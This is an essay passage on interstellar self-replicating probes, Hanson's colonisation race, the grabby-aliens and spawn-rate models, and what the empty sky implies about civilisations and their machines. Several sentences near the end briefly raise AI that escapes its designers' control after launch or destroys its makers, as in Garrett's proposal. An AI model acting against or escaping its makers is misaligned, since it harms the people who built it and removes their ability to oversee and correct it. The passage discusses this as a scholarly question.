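where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. With a cross-section of one square centimetre, *R* is about 31 for the most distant galaxies, and they allow 40. Two probes per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, *R* would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Dust within our own galaxy is much denser, so the probes might have to start from bases outside it.

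The design is equally sensitive to rocket efficiency. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into useful energy, the mass needed to stop a 30-gram payload from half of light speed would rise from 31 tonnes to about 9,500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. They leave out magnetic sails, which could brake against a galaxy's magnetic field and might avoid the problem.

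The 30-gram replicator looks at least as doubtful. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grow into a tree, but an acorn needs soil, air and water and does not have to make computers or rockets. NASA's lunar seed weighed 100 tonnes, over three million times as much, and its designers did not show that it could make all its own parts. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator like Freitas's, and find that collecting the energy would take 754 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. The project could therefore use a much heavier replicator, but it would still need one that works after millions or billions of years in space.

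Direct launches within one galaxy would remove most of the pauses. At a tenth of light speed, the basic crossing would take little more than 1 million years instead of 6 million. Each probe would also be only two or three generations from the original, leaving much less opportunity for copying errors and selection.

### Machines and human crews

People could in principle make the same journey, though sending machines would be much easier. Hart thought human travellers might sleep through the trip, live for thousands of years or use ships where generations were born and died. At a tenth of light speed, a trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years. Jones and a colleague, Barham Smith, wrote in another of the Physics Today letters that human settlers could fill the galaxy within 100 million years.

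One advantage of probes over crewed ships is their lower mass. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. At a tenth of light speed, a 5,000-tonne ship would have kinetic energy equal to about 3.6 years of current world energy use. The equivalent is about four months for a 500-tonne probe and less than a second for a 30-gram replicator. These figures exclude braking fuel and losses, but the ratios would be similar if all three used the same kind of engine.

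A light, solid machine can also survive a violent launch. A probe would have to accelerate at about 9,000 times Earth's gravity to reach half the speed of light along a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Guided artillery shells already withstand accelerations of that order. People could tolerate an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity for months, but the track would then have to be 0.15 light years long.

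Machines could switch themselves off between stars, while a crew that stayed awake would need food, air and a functioning society for the whole trip. But the astrophysicist Jonathan Katz argued in Physics Today that anything resembling a modern computer would surely fail on such a trip, and asked why machines should do better than people. The answer depends on whether a probe could repair itself. It could carry spare parts and several copies of its software, but its repair equipment would also have to last, and nobody has yet built a spacecraft that can maintain itself for a century.

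Once a probe had built a receiver and computers at its destination, software minds could follow at the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a human brain holds about 100 terabytes of information. A link carrying a billion bits a second could send that in about nine days, although no one can yet build such a link between stars. The signal would reach a star 10 light years away in ten years, while a ship at a tenth of light speed would take a hundred. The sender could keep the original at home and send copies to many stars.

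This advantage belongs to minds that can run on computers, which could include copies of human minds. Moravec's transmigrated people or Hanson's ems could travel as an AI would. Hart suggested that robots could carry frozen human embryos and raise them at the destination, so biological humans might also arrive without making the journey as adults. Jones and Smith asked why any species would give the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry its own genes.

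The ease of sending machines therefore doesn't by itself mean that humans are left behind. The designers of the first probe would decide what it carried, but they would have little control over it after launch. At a distance of 10 light years, an instruction and its reply would take 20 years in total, and from the far side of the galaxy they would take well over 100,000 years.

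## Whether rivalry would drive expansion, and what an empty sky shows

A civilisation that could fill the galaxy might prefer not to, and Moravec gave little reason why his machines would expand. Robin Hanson has offered a reason for expansion that doesn't depend on what most of the machines or their makers want. If settlers differ and nobody can restrain them, those who put the most into further settlement will end up occupying the frontier.

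### Hanson's race for the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines settlers who send "seeds" between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first at one keeps it. In *The Great Filter*, he adds that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

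Small differences in pace add up. In the earlier crossing example, probes flew for 100 years between stars and spent 500 years building at each stop. If a few settlers build for only 400 years, they cover ten light years every 500 years instead of every 600. After a million years they are 20,000 light years from home, while the rest have reached about 16,700. Even if 99 percent of the original settlers preferred the slower pace, the faster 1 percent would be first to every star more than 16,700 light years from home.

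The race also determines how colonies spend their resources. If a colony has resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to arrive, then

new colonies per colony = *R* / (*C* · *A*)

At the very front, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds settles at 1. If it were higher, some colonies could send seeds earlier or further, lose more on the way, still replace themselves and pull ahead. Colonies at the front therefore turn almost everything they have into seeds and lose nearly all of them. They would also devote far more resources to each seed if that made it tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light year raises that to one in a million, so each tougher seed is worth a million plain ones.

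Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up with the front, and few stay to build anything lasting.

### What would stop the race

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is explicit about what the argument needs:

- Many independent settlers compete for empty oases.
- They differ in how they colonise, and their descendants inherit the differences.
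- The race continues for many generations.
- No common authority can restrain the settlers at the front.

He thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that all his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years, which is a modest claim for an argument that sounds as general as a law of nature.

A strong central government could stop the race by keeping all settlers alike, but it would have to act early. If rebels left at a tenth of light speed and the government sent ships twice as fast a century later, it would catch them after another century, 20 light years out. Once technology stopped improving, its ships would be no faster than the rebels' and would never catch them. The government would therefore have to exist before the first departures and travel with the settlers, perhaps as goals built into every machine. Error-correcting machines like those Assadi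 describes could do this, at least until somebody else launched a different design.

Longer flights would also weaken the race. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that such flights leave far fewer generations for selection than the short hops of Hanson's settlers, so competition might lead to different strategies.

It is also unclear what would happen behind the front. In 1998 Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether large territories would need to race only at their borders. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model.

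### Little to learn and cheap backups

Civilisations might never race to colonise the galaxy. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, supposes that technology levels off not far beyond our own. Bringing goods back from other stars would rarely be profitable, so civilisations would send probes to gain knowledge, but they would learn little from visiting billions of similar stars. A vast number of intelligent probes might also become dangerous to their makers. Explorers would stop as the discoveries became duller and the risk remained.

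Boredom is a good reason not to launch another mission, but the makers of self-replicating probes need to launch only the first few. Corbet also concedes that his explanation may require every civilisation in the galaxy to refrain, and he roughly guesses that there are 100,000. If each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching replicating probes, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. His best answer is that physical limits would apply to every civilisation, so their choices would not be independent. This works if such probes are impossible to build, but less well if they are merely unappealing, since civilisations can differ in what appeals to them.

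Machines might also be less keen on exploration than people are. Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov, published in May 2026, that civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, which would see no point in expansion for the sake of prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that a civilisation which wanted to survive would want backups elsewhere. A 10-kilogram probe at 1 percent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about 1.25 million dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. He considers backups rational if

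*p* · *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation living in one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the backups. Since *c* is tiny, almost any concern for survival seems to be enough.

However, the formula leaves out the danger that the backups create. If colonies add a chance *q* of destroying their parent civilisation, the benefit is at most (*p* − *q*) · *V*. When *q* is larger than *p*, sending colonies is a mistake even if it requires no resources.

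### Whether colonies would attack each other

The philosopher Phil Torres thinks the added danger could be the larger one. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argued that settlers would become different species with different ideologies and barely understand one another. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a threat. On Earth, governments keep the peace between people who don't trust each other, but a government would struggle to do this across space, because a ship at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because a victim with billions of possible enemies might not know whom to punish. Even a peaceful colony could then decide it was safer to strike first.

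In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković rejects almost every step of this argument. He holds that natural selection produced aggression, so minds with another origin need not be aggressive. He also argues that defenders of a star system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies and information, and could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Plunder would make no sense, he says, because even if settlers had occupied 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. He adds that Torres's case against diversity in space applies equally to diversity on Earth, and he finds the idea of suppressing either repugnant.

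Ćirković is convincing about conquest but less so about attacks made out of fear, because a pre-emptive strike requires neither an aggressive instinct nor an interest in plunder. Hanson's 2008 essay also expects invasion to use more resources than it gains, but allows that weapons that only destroy an oasis might take few enough resources to be practical. A one-tonne object at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 3,300 megatons of TNT, more than sixty times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. One such object would not destroy a civilisation spread through a planetary system, but many could ruin a planet.

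Ćirković also objects to Hanson's picture of life filling every niche, again because that habit comes from natural selection. But Hanson's argument doesn't require the first settlers to have the habit. If they differ from one another and copy themselves, selection starts afresh. The wars Torres describes depend on much the same condition, because they begin when colonies diverge beyond the reach of a common authority. A civilisation that could prevent those wars by keeping its colonies alike could probably prevent the race to colonise as well.

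### Humanity's early date as a clue

Nobody can observe these choices directly, but their results might be visible in the sky. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and keep new civilisations from arising there as independent competitors.

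In the model, evolution must pass several "hard steps" to produce advanced life, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet lasts. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this idea in 1983. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing all of them within time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets are suitable for life, nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future, and humans are surprisingly early.

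Earth's history gives a rough idea of the number of steps. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years by the time it can no longer support complex life. If *e* hard steps took place in that period, the gaps between them should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, but about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use a power of six in most of their estimates and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

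"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity appeared early because there is a deadline. Grabby civilisations expand and prevent others from arising in the space they take. Once they have filled space, no one else can arise in an empty region, so everyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared early. The paper estimates how often grabby civilisations start by assuming that humanity's date is typical of their starting dates.

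They infer the remaining quantity, speed, from the fact that we see no occupied regions. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilisation that starts a billion light years away arrives after a billion years. If the civilisation spreads at half of light speed, its settlers arrive a billion years after the light, and anyone living here between the two arrivals could see them coming. At 90 percent of light speed, the warning lasts only 110 million years. Slow expanders would usually appear as patches much larger than the full Moon, so speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky badly.

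On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe, although there is only about one for every million galaxies. Our descendants could meet such a civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

All this depends heavily on the assumption of hard steps, which Kipping notes a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged. If, for example, large animals had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air, their late appearance reflects the pace of geology more than a series of unlikely events, and the formula exaggerates the advantage of long-lived planets. Long-lived stars are also mostly red dwarfs, many of which may be poor homes for life because they produce intense flares. Corbet reports that early searches for air on two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 were not promising.

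Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take paths quite unlike Earth's, for example on ocean worlds. They also calculate that with six hard steps, humans would be among the earliest 11 percent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But being that early is only a mild coincidence, and hardly requires aliens to explain it.

### One launch per million galaxies

The astronomer David Kipping dropped the hard steps altogether. In his model, every galaxy has the same constant chance of launching an expansion, which then spreads at a fixed speed and leaves no room for observers like us. The model has three inputs: the rate at which launches occur (the spawn rate), the speed, and the earliest time at which a launch is possible. The fraction of the universe filled by now is

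filled fraction = 1 − e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the average number of separate expansions that could have reached a given galaxy. Half of the universe is full when *X* is 0.69. If space did not expand, and leaving out launches from the galaxy itself, *X* would be

*X* = (π/3) · *N* · *λ* · *u*³ · *T*⁴

Here *N* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, *λ* the spawn rate, *u* the speed and *T* the time since launches became possible. Three of the four powers of *T* come from the growing volume an expansion can cover, and the fourth from the growing number of launches. Kipping's full calculation allows for the expansion of space.

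To estimate the start time, he assumes that evolution takes about 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth. The earlier date in the table is based on rocky planets forming almost immediately after the Big Bang. The later date adds 2.8 billion years, because the oldest well-dated rocky planets formed about 11 billion years ago.

| Speed | First possible launch, after the Big Bang | Launches that would fill half the universe by now |
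|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

These are totals for the whole period, not yearly rates. In the middle row the spawn rate is 1.1 × 10^−7 per galaxy per billion years, which adds up to about one launch per million galaxies over the 9.3 billion years available.

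The change from empty to full is abrupt. With ten times as many launches as in the middle row, 99.9 percent of the universe would be full, and with a tenth as many, only 7 percent. Speed matters even more, because the volume each launch can fill grows with the cube of its average speed, including stops. The probes in the earlier crossing example fly at a tenth of light speed but advance at only a sixtieth of it, because they pause to build. At that pace, filling half the universe would take 216 times as many launches as at a steady tenth of light speed, or about one per 4,600 galaxies. Probes that flew directly from one galaxy to the next would lose much less time.

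### Observers in the empty part

The fact that nobody has filled our own galaxy may not mean that launches are rarer than these figures. If expansion prevents new observers from arising, they can exist only where it has not arrived. Even in a universe that was 99.9 percent full, everyone like us would live in the remaining 0.1 percent and find it empty. We therefore can't infer how much of the universe is full from the emptiness of our own region, which weakens the Hart-Tipler argument.

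Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should think of themselves as random members of the observers who actually exist. Kipping finds that this gives almost no reason to prefer an empty universe to a nearly full one. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes with more observers. If observers and launches become common together, then

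number of observers ∝ *λ* · e^(−*kλ*)

where *k* combines the speed, the time available and the density of galaxies. A low spawn rate means few civilisations, and a high one leaves them little room. The number of observers is greatest when 63 percent of the universe is full. Kipping acknowledges that there is no settled theory of such reasoning, so the 63 percent follows from a contested assumption and is not a measurement.

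Our observations of the sky are better evidence than our existence. An expansion that started a billion light years away and spread at a tenth of light speed would be visible to us for about nine billion years before it arrived, again ignoring cosmic expansion. If such expansions were common and changed the look of galaxies, we should see some. Ivliev cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies where machines had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious cases. So if expansions have filled much of the universe, they are probably either very fast or hard to see.

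### Quiet expansion

Ivliev expects machines to be hard to see. They would send small probes, leave them dormant for long periods and use little power, so a search for waste heat would miss them. He calls his proposal the "quiet expansion filter", but he thinks the most likely explanation for the silence is that no old civilisation capable of autonomous industry in space ever arose close enough to reach us, not that quiet machines surround us. If such a civilisation had arisen nearby, some of its probes or their remains should be in the Solar System. But searches for such objects on the Moon and among the asteroids have barely begun, so the failure to find any is weak evidence so far.

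Machines trying to stay quiet would also have to win Hanson's race or prevent it. The race favours colonies that consume whatever lets them grow fast, whether or not others notice. Expanding quietly across a galaxy therefore seems to require the same lasting control over distant colonies that would stop the race.

Hanson suggests in his 1998 paper that an expansion could also escape notice if its front passed long ago, leaving a depleted region with a few untouched oases such as ours. Projects to collect all the starlight might grow too slowly for settlers in a hurry, which would explain why so much of it goes unused. But as he notes in his 2008 essay, settlers who stayed behind at even a few oases could soon repopulate the whole neighbourhood, so the region would remain quiet only if almost nobody stayed.

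### What silence implies for Moravec's last step

Moravec's last step is about what happens after a civilisation builds machines cleverer than itself, so how much the silence counts against it depends on how many civilisations have got that far. On the figures in the middle row of Kipping's table, if one civilisation per galaxy had built such machines and even one in 100,000 of those civilisations had launched an expansion, 99.9 percent of the universe would now be full. In that case, either nearly all the machines stayed at home, or we live in one of the last gaps and haven't noticed the expansion elsewhere. If there had been only one such civilisation for every ten million galaxies, 93 percent of the universe would still be empty even if every one of them had ended as Moravec predicted.

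Some researchers suspect that AI explains the silence. Ivliev cites Michael Garrett, who proposed in 2024 that AI may destroy civilisations before they settle other planets. But machines that had destroyed their makers could still expand, and from a distance they would look much like any other expanding civilisation. Garrett's proposal explains the silence only if the machines also perish or stay where they are. Humans might still lose control of the Earth in that case.

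The number of other civilisations is unknown, and astronomers may learn more about it by studying simple life than by continuing to find no sign of civilisations. If they found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, the difficulty of life starting would no longer be a possible reason for civilisations to be rare. The empty sky would then be stronger evidence that civilisations usually fail before they can expand, or that their machines stay at home.
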